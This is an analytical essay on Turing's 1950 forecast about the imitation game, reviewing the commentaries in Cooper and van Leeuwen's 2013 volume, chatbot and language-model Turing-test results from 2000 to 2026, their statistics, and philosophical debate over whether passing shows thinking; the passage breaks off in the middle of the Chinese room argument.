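# Turing's predictions about machine intelligence, as judged in Cooper and van Leeuwen's "Alan Turing: His Work and Impact" (2013)

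## The volume and what Turing forecast about the imitation game

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936 and helped to break German ciphers during the Second World War. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years a computer could imitate a person in typed conversation so well that ordinary questioners would correctly identify it no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. People have argued ever since about whether and when the forecast came true, and what follows if it did.

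In *Alan Turing: His Work and Impact* (2013), the logician S. Barry Cooper and the computer scientist Jan van Leeuwen brought that forecast back to the attention of specialists. They reprinted many of the most important papers from Turing's four-volume *Collected Works* with short commentaries by present-day experts. Elsevier published the volume on 3 May 2013. Part I covers computability and proof, Part II covers cryptology, complexity and number theory, and Part III, "Building a Brain", covers intelligent machines. Part IV covers morphogenesis, the growth of pattern and form in living things.

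The 1950 paper is in Part III with ten commentaries by nine people. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin introduces it. The reprint is followed by commentaries from the philosophers Daniel Dennett, Peter Millican and Luciano Floridi, the computer scientists Mark Bishop and David Harel, and Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher who contributes two essays, including "The Mythical Turing Test". ("Turing test" is the later name for Turing's game when people use it to decide whether a machine thinks.) The last two commentators, Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick, had staged the game with real judges in 2008 and 2012, and staged it again in 2014, as Warwick and Shah (2016) recount in *The Reaction to Turing2014*. Part III also reprints two BBC radio scripts, from 1951 and 1952, in which Turing returned to the question of when a machine might succeed.

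### The rules of the game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with one in clearer terms, and began with a parlour game that involves no machine. The players are a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. They communicate in typescript or through an intermediary, so that the interrogator cannot use their voices as clues.

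A tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly, and may lie. If asked about the length of his hair, he can describe a woman's cut. B tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman does her little good, since A can say the same. At the end, the interrogator has to say which of X and Y is the woman.

Turing then has a machine take A's part, and replaces the original question with whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. The questions can cover nearly any field. In Turing's specimen exchange, the hidden party declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and is asked to add 34957 to 70764. After about 30 seconds it answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Turing did not comment on the error, but it looks deliberate,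 since arithmetic that was too quick or too accurate would give the machine away.

Turing was inconsistent about who plays B. In the opening version it is a woman, but a restatement some pages later has "the part of B being taken by a man". Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counted four line-ups in the paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man. Some commentators have concluded that the machine is supposed to impersonate a woman. Jack Copeland, introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), thought this unlikely, since Turing described the test without that feature both later in the paper and on the radio. In Copeland's view, the man-and-woman game provides the score the machine has to beat, so there is no fixed percentage. If interrogators go wrong in a quarter of the games between a man and a woman, a machine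 matches the man once they go wrong in a quarter of its games too.

Whoever plays B, this is a paired test. The interrogator questions a hidden human and a hidden machine in the same session and must say which is which. In a one-to-one test, the interrogator questions a single hidden party and must say whether it is human or machine. Turing's radio versions were one-to-one, as are many of the tests people have run since.

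### The 30 per cent forecast

The percentage appears only at the start of section 6 of the paper, where Turing set out some personal beliefs before answering objections. Turing predicted that about fifty years later it would be "possible to programme" computers that could store some 10⁹ binary digits to play the game well. After five minutes of questions, "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70 per cent chance of making "the right identification". Interrogators would therefore fail to identify the machine at least 30 per cent of the time, a share known as the misidentification rate. The storage figure is also a prediction, as is Turing's remark two sentences later that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction.

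An error rate of 30 per cent is a modest target. In a paired test, an interrogator who guesses at random is wrong half the time, so a machine that interrogators could not distinguish from a person would reach 50 per cent. If the interrogator detects the machine in a share *d* of sessions and guesses in the rest, the share of right answers is *d* + (1 − *d*)/2. This is at most 0.7 when *d* is at most 0.4, so Turing's forecast would still come true if interrogators detected the machine in two sessions out of five.

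Turing's forecast may demand more of a machine when the comparison is with a human impostor. The computer scientist Jim Gray, in *What Next?* (1999), wrote that judges in the man-and-woman game seem to be right about 70 per cent of the time. If so, Turing was forecasting that a machine would do as well as a man does, which is the standard at the start of Turing's paper. But Gray wrote only that "it seems" so, and Turing gave no figure for the human game. A separate dispute is whether 30 per cent is a pass mark or only a guess about how far engineers would have got by a certain date.

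Turing's "average interrogator" can be read in two ways. The natural reading is an ordinary person with no special knowledge, and in 1952 Turing did say that the judges should not be experts on machines. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that the phrase refers primarily to a statistical abstraction, the mean of many people's judgements. The two readings are compatible, and in practice a tester needs a large enough pool of non-experts, though Turing did not say how large. With 30 sessions and a true rate of 70 per cent right answers, chance alone will typically shift the result by about eight percentage points either way, so a result just above or below 70 per cent in one small trial is weak evidence of whether a machine has met the forecast.

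Turing did not say whether the five minutes of questioning in his prediction were for each hidden party or for the pair. The sentence reads more easily as five minutes in all, which is how Gray took it, and on that reading the machine faces perhaps two and a half minutes of questions. Short sessions leave less time for awkward questions, and a machine can use up some of that time by giving long answers. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, point out that in a recent online test of the language model GPT-4.5 the interrogators had to divide five minutes between the two parties. They also object to the time limit, because the five minutes come from Turing's prediction and the rules of the game set no duration. When they ran both the machine game and the man-and-woman game with no limit, their participants took more than five minutes over each.

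Taken literally, Turing's phrase "possible to programme" makes the forecast about what programmers could do by about 2000, whether or not anybody did it. Earlier in the paper, Turing had set aside the machines then in existence and said the question was whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well. Such a weak forecast is hard to refute, because even if no program of the year 2000 reached 30 per cent, a defender can reply that somebody could have written one for the machines of the day, had they known how.

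The literal wording of Turing's forecast favours the reading that a program could be written, but the check he proposed favours the reading that one would exist. In section 7, in a passage that Gonçalves says has received little attention, Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his beliefs would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described", which requires an actual program. He then asked what steps researchers should take in the meantime if the experiment was to succeed, which suggests that the forecast depended on somebody doing the work. The check seems the better guide to what Turing was prepared to be judged on. Gonçalves, however, stopped short of treating the passage as a plan for a laboratory trial. He reads the game as a thought experiment and the 30 per cent as a round number standing for a change in how people would talk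 about machines. Yet in a later essay, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he still judged Turing by his timescale, describing a fifty-year project that took more than seventy years.

### What Turing said on the radio

Turing returned to the subject in a BBC talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", first broadcast on 15 May 1951. Jones (2004) quotes the prediction from the BBC's transcript in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. Turing thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably be programmed to answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or the machine was replying. The questioning would resemble an oral examination, but with both sides typing.

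The date is the same as in 1950, but there is no time limit, average interrogator or percentage. "Extremely difficult to guess" also sounds like a higher standard than a 30 per cent misidentification rate, because an interrogator who is right seven times in ten is not finding it extremely difficult. If Turing meant the words strictly, the rate should be close to chance.

Eight months later Turing appeared to say something very different. On 10 January 1952 the BBC recorded a discussion, "Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said to Think?", between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, and broadcast it four days later. Turing described a one-to-one test with a jury, in which the machine has to pretend to be a man and passes only if the pretence is "reasonably convincing". *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation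 Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot in IEEE Spectrum, reports that when Newman raised the case in which the machine is to stand any chance with "no questions barred", Turing estimated "at least 100 years". The estimate was almost certainly deliberate, since the four men were reading from prepared remarks they had already revised.

Proudfoot concludes that it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass the test around 2000, and credits the argument to Copeland, who wrote the volume's introduction to the radio scripts. Warwick and Shah, two other contributors, take the 1952 remarks as describing a harder test. In their 2016 book they write that a stronger test would last longer than five minutes and require the machine to convince more than half of the judges, "as Turing felt in 1952". "Reasonably convincing" does not necessarily mean convincing a majority, so the threshold is partly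 their own interpretation. But the general idea is sound, and it removes most of the conflict between Turing's 1950 and 1952 statements.

The 1952 test must be harder because of who asks the questions and for how long, since Turing had allowed questions on almost any subject in 1950 too. An average person with a few minutes will mostly make small talk, and may never hit on the question that would expose the machine. A review of two earlier books on Turing, *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*, makes much the same point about the 1950 sentence. It argues that Turing could consistently believe the sentence and also believe that certain questions would easily unmask the computer, provided an average interrogator was unlikely to think of them. With no time limit and someone like Newman drawing up the questions, a machine that did respectably in the short game might have no chance.

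The 1951 talk is harder to fit in because it combines the early date of the 1950 paper with a standard that sounds closer to the one in 1952. Proudfoot does not discuss it. Turing may have grown more cautious over those eight months, but it seems likelier that the talk was a loose summary of the paper for listeners who had not read it. Jones notices the same looseness elsewhere in the broadcast, where Turing spoke of programming a machine "to think" much more freely than in print. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

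Turing's 1950 prediction is the one to score, because it is the only one that specifies an interrogator, a length of time and a number. Its deadline was about 2000. Turing's estimate to Newman was that no machine would manage the unrestricted game until at least 2052, so an earlier success would show that he had been too pessimistic.

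## Whether machines met the 30 per cent forecast, and when

No machine had come close to meeting Turing's forecast by his deadline. The best-known trial of the imitation game was then the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that the American businessman Hugh Loebner had sponsored since 1991. At the January 2000 contest, the judges were reportedly wrong 9 per cent of the time after five minutes, whereas Turing had forecast at least 30 per cent.

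The Loebner contests could measure a program's success only coarsely. Shah and Warwick (2010), in *From the Buzzing in Turing's Head to Machine Intelligence Contests*, complain that the rules kept changing. Judges had to keep to a single topic until 1995. They questioned one hidden party at a time until 2003 and two in parallel from 2004. The time allowed ranged from five minutes to more than twenty. From 2004 to 2009, except in 2008, each contest had only four judges, so a program's misidentification rate could be 25 or 50 per cent but nothing in between.

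Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick, who wrote "Conversation, Deception and Intelligence" and "Turing's Future" for the volume, also organised tests of the forecast. In October 2008 the Loebner contest moved to the University of Reading, where they tested Turing's prediction more or less as he had worded it. Each interrogator had five minutes in total to question both hidden parties. Shah also included control pairs of two machines or two humans, an innovation according to Cambridge Blog's *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (2016).

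*The Imitation Game*, Mark Bishop's journal editorial of November 2009, gives a deception rate of 25 per cent for the best program, Elbot. Bishop, who also has a commentary in the volume, pointed out that this was five percentage points short of the forecast even on the least demanding reading of "five minutes". He still thought it "very likely" that a program would meet the time-limited forecast in the next few years.

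The philosopher Luciano Floridi, another contributor, took part with colleagues in nine of the Reading tests, and they wrote that it was easy to tell the people from the machines. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, reply that the group identified the hidden parties correctly in only five of the nine tests, and in the other four mistook people for machines and machines for people. Nine tests are too few to yield a useful misidentification rate, but the programs of 2008 were evidently harder to identify than the group thought.

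The next round took place at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker. Warwick (2012), in *Man versus machine*, announced it for 23 June 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth. By the organisers' later account, their best machine did better in 2012 than in 2008, but none passed 30 per cent until 2014, after the volume came out in May 2013. The best score at Bletchley Park was therefore between 25 and 30 per cent.

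One aim in 2012 was to compare different versions of the test. Warwick and Shah hold that the paired test is harder for a machine than the one-to-one test, even though interrogators spend only half as long with the machine, most likely because they can compare it with a real person. Bishop reports that Jack Copeland had preferred the paired test because the one-to-one test is biased against the machine. An interrogator who suspects everybody can answer "machine" every time and never be fooled. The paired test prevents this because one of the two respondents must be human. Both effects are probably real, and which is larger will depend on how suspicious the interrogators are and how good the program is.

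### Eugene Goostman in 2014

Two years after Bletchley Park, Warwick and Shah announced that a machine had passed. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, describe the tests, which they held at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014. Thirty judges each held five paired conversations of five minutes, meeting a different program and a different person each time. They knew that one party was human and the other a machine. Aaron Sloman, another of the volume's contributors, was one of the judges, according to the blog post *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*

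The winning program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Ten of its 30 judges, or 33 per cent, failed to identify it as a machine. The rate was 27 per cent for Elbot, 20 for JFred, 13 for Ultra Hal and 7 for Cleverbot.

The judges could mark each party as human, machine or unsure. Six marked Goostman as human and four were unsure, but many reports wrongly said that it had convinced ten judges that it was a real person. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* repeated the error while reporting an objection to the result. Warwick and Shah counted the four unsure judges because they had not made "the right identification", which fits the literal wording of Turing's sentence. But the game as Turing described it does not allow "unsure" as an answer.

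Counting "unsure" for the machine also means that a machine could pass by saying nothing, as Warwick and Shah themselves point out. Cleverbot sent only blank replies in one of its Royal Society conversations, apparently because of a technical fault, and the judge was unsure about it. Cleverbot's 7 per cent amounts to two judges out of 30, so half its score seems to have come from that fault.

The published verdicts are detailed enough to work out roughly what would have happened if the judges had had to choose.

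| Verdict on Goostman | Verdict on the human | Judges | Likely answer if they had to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | 2 | Wrong |
| Unsure | Machine | 1 | Wrong |
| Human | Human | 4 | Toss-up |
| Unsure | Unsure | 1 | Toss-up |
| Machine | Machine | 2 | Toss-up |
| Unsure | Human | 2 | Right |
| Machine | Unsure | 1 | Right |
| Machine | Human | 17 | Right |

Three judges would probably have picked the wrong party, and seven gave both parties the same mark. If those seven had each tossed a coin, the expected number of wrong answers would have been 3 + 7/2 = 6.5 out of 30, or 22 per cent. To reach 30 per cent, Goostman would have needed at least six of the seven tosses to go its way, and the chance of that is about one in 16. This reconstruction is rough, because judges who knew they had to choose might have questioned the parties differently, but it suggests that Goostman passed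 because of the score sheet.

The better-known complaint is that the program posed as a 13-year-old writing in a foreign language, which excused its bad grammar and ignorance. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*, a blog post from that week in 2014, adds that the program's methods were old. It compares them to those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions, and finds the same keyword-triggered replies and vague evasions that Loebner contestants had used for two decades.

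One of Warwick and Shah's two replies about the boy is that in most of the ten successful conversations the program did not reveal who it was supposed to be. That is accurate, since it mentioned being a boy or coming from Ukraine in only four of them. But of the six judges who called it human, at least four took it for a non-native speaker of English, and two of those four also took it for a teenager. Its broken English gave it an excuse whether or not it mentioned Odessa.

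Their other reply is better. A machine that imitates human conversation needs some sort of character, or the judges will soon find it out. Turing's rules allow the machine to lie and set no minimum age, so the persona was legitimate, though it made the task much easier than imitating an educated adult. Shah's own assessment was more guarded than the announcement. In *Turing's Imitation Game*, an interview about the book with Warwick, Shah (2016) said that the kinds of machines Turing envisaged, able to play the game satisfactorily, did not yet exist.

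### What 12 or 30 judges can show

Even on Warwick and Shah's own scoring, the panel was too small to show whether Goostman had reached 30 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true misidentification rates reasonably compatible with a result. One standard version, the Wilson interval, includes every true rate *p* within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error for *n* judges is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

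Elbot's 25 per cent is usually given as three judges out of twelve, which puts the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate at 8.9 to 53.2 per cent. If the true rate were 8.9 per cent, the standard error would be √(0.089 × 0.911/12), or 0.082, and 0.089 + 1.96 × 0.082 comes to 0.25, the observed rate. The upper limit is the rate at which subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 0.25. For Goostman's ten judges out of 30, the interval runs from 19 to 51 per cent.

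Both intervals extend well above and below 30 per cent, so Elbot's true rate may have reached 30 per cent in 2008, and Goostman's may have fallen short of it in 2014. A program with a true rate of exactly 30 per cent would fool three or fewer of twelve judges about half the time.

A high score by luck was more likely in 2014 because five programs competed and only the best one made the news. Together they averaged 20 per cent. A program with a true rate of 20 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of fooling ten or more judges out of 30. If all five had that rate and their results were independent, the chance of at least one fooling ten or more would be about 27 per cent. The programs probably differed in quality, but a top score of 33 per cent would not be very surprising even if they did not.

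Warwick and Shah argue from Turing's later talk of a "jury" that a dozen judges are enough and hundreds are unnecessary. A dozen are enough only if the machine does far better than the forecast. Seven of 12 judges, or 14 of 30, have to be wrong before the confidence interval excludes 30 per cent. If the observed rate is one in three, as Goostman's was, excluding 30 per cent takes more than 700 judges.

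### Language models from 2024 onwards

Large language models, which learn to predict the next word from vast amounts of text, did far better. The earliest strong results came from one-to-one tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, published by 2024. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises two of them. In a public online test with conversations of about five minutes, GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7 per cent of games. In a controlled test, interrogators judged it human 54 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ELIZA and 67 per cent for real people. They therefore mistook a third of the real people for machines, which suggests they were suspicious judges of the kind Copeland worried about.

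Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, later ran the paired test. They circulated their results in 2025 and published the final article, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online platform, and randomly assigned each to be an interrogator or a hidden human. Each game lasted five minutes, with the two conversations shown side by side, and interrogators could not answer "unsure".

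UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games when it had a "persona" prompt, which described a character to play. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same prompt, in 56 per cent. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36 per cent for GPT-4.5 and 38 per cent for LLaMa. The baselines were ELIZA at 23 per cent and the older model GPT-4o at 21 per cent.

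Jones and Bergen set the pass mark at chance, 50 per cent, so accounts of the study say that the models failed without a persona. Their scores of 36 and 38 per cent would both satisfy Turing's forecast of 30 per cent, though not by a wide margin.

The sampling error can be checked using a later paper, *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well various AI models could spot the human in 557 pairs of conversations from the study, excluding the shortest. It also reports that the original interrogators, judging the same pairs, were right only 39.85 per cent of the time against models with a persona. The paper's percentages imply about 271 such games with 163 wrong answers, which gives a confidence interval of 54 to 66 per cent for the misidentification rate. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because each interrogator played several games, but 30 per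 cent is far below the interval.

Across the remaining games, which involved GPT-4o, ELIZA and the models without a persona, the interrogators were wrong 31 per cent of the time. The interval of 26 to 37 per cent includes 30 per cent, so the clear result depends on the persona. As with Goostman, somebody had to choose a helpful character, this time an introverted, nerdy student steeped in internet culture. Short, offhand replies are believable from such a student, but the character doesn't excuse broken English or failing to follow a question. In the undergraduate half of the study, the machine was also compared with real students.

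Jones and Bergen also answer the complaint that five minutes shared between two parties is too short. This complaint is linked to the volume because Warwick and Shah attach Sloman's name to the view that each party should get five minutes. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, describes a replication with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes per game, or about seven and a half per party. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent, both with the persona, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. The extra time seems to have helped interrogators against the weak program but made little difference against LLaMa. Hager and colleagues likewise found that human accuracy in the five-minute games stayed near chance at most conversation lengths.

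GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, picked out the human in 89 per cent of the same pairs. Turing's forecast, however, was about average human interrogators, and Dolan reports that most of them stuck to small talk about daily life and opinions.

ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, fooled 23 per cent of interrogators in a paired test in which they had to choose which party was human. Elbot fooled 25 per cent in 2008, and Goostman would probably have fooled 22 per cent under the same rule. The comparison is loose because the judges and other conditions differed, but it gives little sign that chatbots had moved much closer to Turing's 30 per cent in forty or fifty years, before language models brought the large gain.

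The forecast therefore came true by 2025 at the latest, about 25 years after Turing's date, or by 2024 if one-to-one tests count. An earlier model might also have met it, but UC San Diego describes the 2025 study as the first rigorous test of language models by Turing's own three-party method. Bishop's prediction of the "next few years" was right if the Goostman result of 2014 is accepted; otherwise, the forecast came true about fifteen years after his editorial.

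## Whether meeting the forecast shows that a machine thinks

With a persona, GPT-4.5 persuaded interrogators to pick it as the human in 73 per cent of games, more than twice the error rate Turing had forecast. Whether that is any evidence that GPT-4.5 thinks depends on how much one reads into Turing's sentence. As a prediction, it concerns only how often interrogators would be wrong by about the year 2000. Some people also treat the 30 per cent as a pass mark for the Turing test, and many treat passing the test as a criterion of thought. Both assumptions are needed to conclude from the 73 per cent that GPT-4.5 thinks.

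The volume's contributors disagree about whether meeting the forecast would show that a machine thinks. Aaron Sloman accepts only the prediction. Huma Shah and Kevin Warwick have used 30 per cent as a pass mark, but deny that passing shows human-like intelligence. Daniel Dennett, in a 1985 essay, considered the imitation game a real test of thinking.

### Sloman's case that Turing proposed no test

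In "The Mythical Turing Test", Sloman finds it more defensible to read Turing's 1950 paper as making a technological prediction, and calls it a mistake to think that Turing was proposing a test for intelligence. One of his reasons is that Turing was "far too intelligent to propose a test with so many flaws". In Sloman's view, the prediction served mainly to give Turing a single framework for discussing and refuting common arguments against intelligent machines.

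The layout of the paper supports him. The 30 per cent forecast opens its longest section, and Turing spends the rest of that section answering nine objections. One came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. In reply, Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet, and asked whether Jefferson would still call the machine an "easy contrivance" if its answers were good. The game is useful here because the objector has to say what a machine would fail to do. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, an article for the paper's 75th anniversary, likewise contrasts its playful spirit with the sober benchmark people have made of it.

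In reply, Diane Proudfoot (2020) points out in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* that Turing repeatedly called the game a "test", and in 1950 also a "criterion" for thinking. Proudfoot had answered an earlier statement of Sloman's view with Turing's line from the 1952 broadcast, "that's my test". Turing's reply to Jefferson similarly expects people who give up the objection from consciousness to be "willing to accept our test".

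Proudfoot agrees that Turing was too intelligent to propose a test with these flaws, but thinks they count only against the usual interpretation, that a machine is intelligent if it behaves as if it were. If Turing meant something else, he could still have proposed a test that didn't have these flaws.

Proudfoot's argument is more convincing, since it is hard to explain away Turing calling the imitation game his test. But Sloman is right that the sentence beginning "I believe that in about fifty years' time" is plainly a prediction. On his reading, GPT-4.5 fulfilled that prediction about 25 years late, but we can't conclude from this whether it thinks. The result does weaken any objection that no machine could keep up such a conversation. It doesn't affect Jefferson's objection, which was about what the machine felt.

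### Whether 30 per cent is a pass mark

Warwick and Shah argue that Turing's forecast sets a pass mark. They concede that he never explicitly set out rules for passing, and that the sentence reads more like a prediction. But they treat it as a rule because it is the only place where he gave the game definite parameters. On their reading, a machine passes if interrogators fail to identify it in at least three out of every ten five-minute tests.

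But Turing described success in other ways, none of which uses this number. At the start of the 1950 paper, the machine has to do as well as a man pretending to be a woman. In the 1952 broadcast, where Turing did talk about passing, the machine has to fool "a considerable portion" of a jury. Warwick and Shah quote that passage themselves. The number would also be a strange pass mark for indistinguishability, since a machine can reach it while interrogators still give the right answer seven times in ten.

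Shah has been more cautious when speaking alone than in the joint papers. In the 2016 publisher's interview about Shah and Warwick's book, Shah said only that the 2014 result "could be said to be the first challenge being overcome". Shah added that even this depended on interpreting one of Turing's statements while ignoring what came before and after it. Shah thinks the point of the game is to find out whether a machine could keep giving good answers to whatever a judge chose to ask. A machine could reach 30 per cent in five minutes of chat and still be far from able to do this.

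The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, a blog post from June 2014, objected that Turing had made a prediction and never set a number as the condition for passing. He thought it more important that Turing's examples set a much higher standard. In one, about a sonnet, the examiner asks why the poem compares someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. The machine says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas.

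Aaronson asked an online version of Goostman, possibly not the latest, how many legs a camel has. It answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave the same answer for an ant. He also presented it with the computer scientist Stuart Shieber's analogy that trying to reach artificial intelligence by fooling ever more naive people is like trying to fly by jumping higher and higher on a pogo stick.

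The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objects to counting fooled judges at all. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* (Skywritings, 2019), a post whose text dates it to 2014, he calls Turing's 30 per cent figure a throwaway remark. He grants that programs of the day could meet it but thinks this is meaningless. In his view, Turing set cognitive science the task of building a system that can do everything a person with a mind can do, for a lifetime if need be. Whether people can tell the system from a person matters only near the end, once it has those capacities.

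Harnad's standard is sensible for a science of the mind, but he overstates Turing's support for it when he writes that the test was never about fooling anyone. Turing scored the game by how often the interrogator "decides wrongly", and in 1952 he wanted the jury to be "taken in by the pretence". The Gallup poll that Turing dismissed as absurd was a survey of how people use the words "machine" and "think".

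GPT-4.5's score of 73 per cent is above both 30 per cent and chance, so the choice of pass mark hardly matters. The result does less to answer the objections about the quality of conversation. A current language model could easily answer Aaronson's camel question and discuss Mr Pickwick, but most of the interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 made small talk, so their verdicts are poor evidence of whether it could meet the standard of the sonnet exchange. Harnad asks that a machine pass for a lifetime, and even the longer replication with GPT-5 gave interrogators only fifteen minutes.

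### From passing to thinking

After the 2014 announcement, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London said that Goostman had of course not passed the test, since human-level AI was still very far off. Warwick and Shah agree that Goostman had nothing like human-level intelligence, but they conclude that a machine can pass without it, and that passing shows only "a capability in communication".

Their most vivid argument is that a silent machine can pass under their scoring, yet it might be switched off, and it would be ridiculous to call a switched-off computer intelligent. But this is at least as good an argument against counting "unsure" in the machine's favor. Judges who had to choose would have little trouble identifying a silent machine if the other party was chatting normally.

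Warwick and Shah also go too far when they write that Turing never referred to the game as any indication of intelligence. Turing used the word "criterion" in his 1950 paper, and they themselves describe the paper's idea as that we would have to concede that a successful machine was thinking. They can appeal to the difference between thinking and thinking like a human, since Turing himself asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. But they are wrong to add that a machine that fails would have to count as a non-thinker, both because it might think in a different way and because their own judges took several real people for machines.

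According to Proudfoot, Dennett argued in 1985 that success in the game is a sign of thought because the game is so hard. He thought Turing had meant it as a "conversation-stopper", a simple test that was surely strong enough to satisfy the sternest sceptic. A machine that could converse well on any subject would have shown everything a sceptic could reasonably ask for. But this argument needs a severe test, and a 30 per cent error rate among judges after five minutes is too low a bar. ELIZA reached 23 per cent with almost no grasp of what anyone typed.

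Wheeler (2020) notes in *Deceptive Appearances* that the usual explanation is behaviourist. On this view, intelligence is just a disposition to give sensible replies, whatever the questions. Proudfoot objects that the game measures the interrogator's response rather than the machine's behaviour, and that a gullible interrogator can be wrong. Proudfoot also argues that a behaviourist would not need deception or a human rival, and could set the machine a series of problems instead.

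GPT-4.5's score is also a problem for anyone who wants the machine's behaviour to match a person's. Interrogators picked the model as the human over the real person much more often than chance would predict, so they were detecting some difference between the two and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who reversed all their answers would have been right nearly three times in four.

The philosopher James Moor treats the game as a source of evidence. We believe that other people think because this explains what they do, and a machine that passed a rigorous test would give us similar grounds for believing that it thinks. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, grants that this view has an advantage, because evidence can be outweighed and one good game need not cancel several bad ones. But Proudfoot denies that Turing was trying to infer what went on inside the machine.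 In the 1952 discussion, Max Newman said that the test did not allow anyone to "go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed.

Moor's view is still reasonable, whether or not it was Turing's. On that view, the strength of GPT-4.5's 73 per cent score as evidence depends on how likely a machine that does not think would be to score as well. Simple keyword programs have never come close to that score, which is some reason to take it seriously. But the same model scored 36 per cent without its persona, and it is hard to believe that a paragraph about a nerdy student gave it the ability to think. Much of the score must therefore reflect how the model presented itself.

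### Proudfoot's alternative

Proudfoot's own interpretation starts from a report Turing wrote in 1948. In it he called intelligence an "emotional" concept, and said that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He then described an experiment in which a poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who works out moves by following written rules. The player may find it quite hard to tell which. Turing said he had done something like this. Proudfoot regards the experiment as the first version of the imitation game, with the 1950 version extending it from chess to any subject.

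Philosophers call a concept response-dependent if whether it applies depends on how suitable observers respond in suitable conditions. Colour is the standard example. On one theory, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Proudfoot attributes a similar view of thinking to Turing, that a computer thinks if an average interrogator finds it intelligent in an unrestricted imitation game in the actual world. Unlike the theory of colour, this view gives only a sufficient condition.

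The last few words are there to exclude a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and simply looks up the next one. It would do well in the game without thinking, but there are too many possible conversations for anyone to build it. Proudfoot finds support in the 1952 discussion, where Newman complained about imaginary machines that would take thousands of millions of years to choose a chess move. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty.

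This interpretation explains why Turing tested the interrogator's reaction and why he wanted average people as interrogators. It also comes closest to making GPT-4.5 a thinker, since GPT-4.5 is a real machine that did very well with ordinary interrogators who could ask about anything. But the games had a time limit, and there was no man-and-woman game to show how often a human impostor succeeds. Proudfoot takes that comparison to settle whether a machine has done well. She has shown no eagerness to say that a machine has passed. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) lists recent claims that language models can pass the test as one of the things fuelling hype and anxiety about AI.

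A harder problem is that people's responses change. Turing wrote in 1948 that one man might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, did not. The psychologist Robert Epstein (2008), in *Parsing the Turing Test*, recalls talking to ELIZA nearly four decades earlier, when he would have guessed, wrongly, that truly intelligent machines were just around the corner. If the public learns to recognise the habits of language models, GPT-4.5 might do badly in a repeat of the same trial, even though the model had not changed. Either it would then have stopped thinking, or one of the two sets of interrogators was not "normal" in the sense the theory needs. The theory needs a definition of "normal" that settles which of these is true, and "average" is not specific enough.

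### The Chinese room

Mark Bishop's commentary in the volume deals with the best-known argument that a machine could pass and understand nothing, the Chinese room. The philosopher John Searle published it in 1980. He imagines himself alone in a room, following a program for responding to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. It has these steps:

1. By following the program, Searle produces answers as good as a native speaker's.
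2. He still does not understand a word of Chinese.
3. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks. In Searle's words, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes them, it "has nothing more than I have".
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding.

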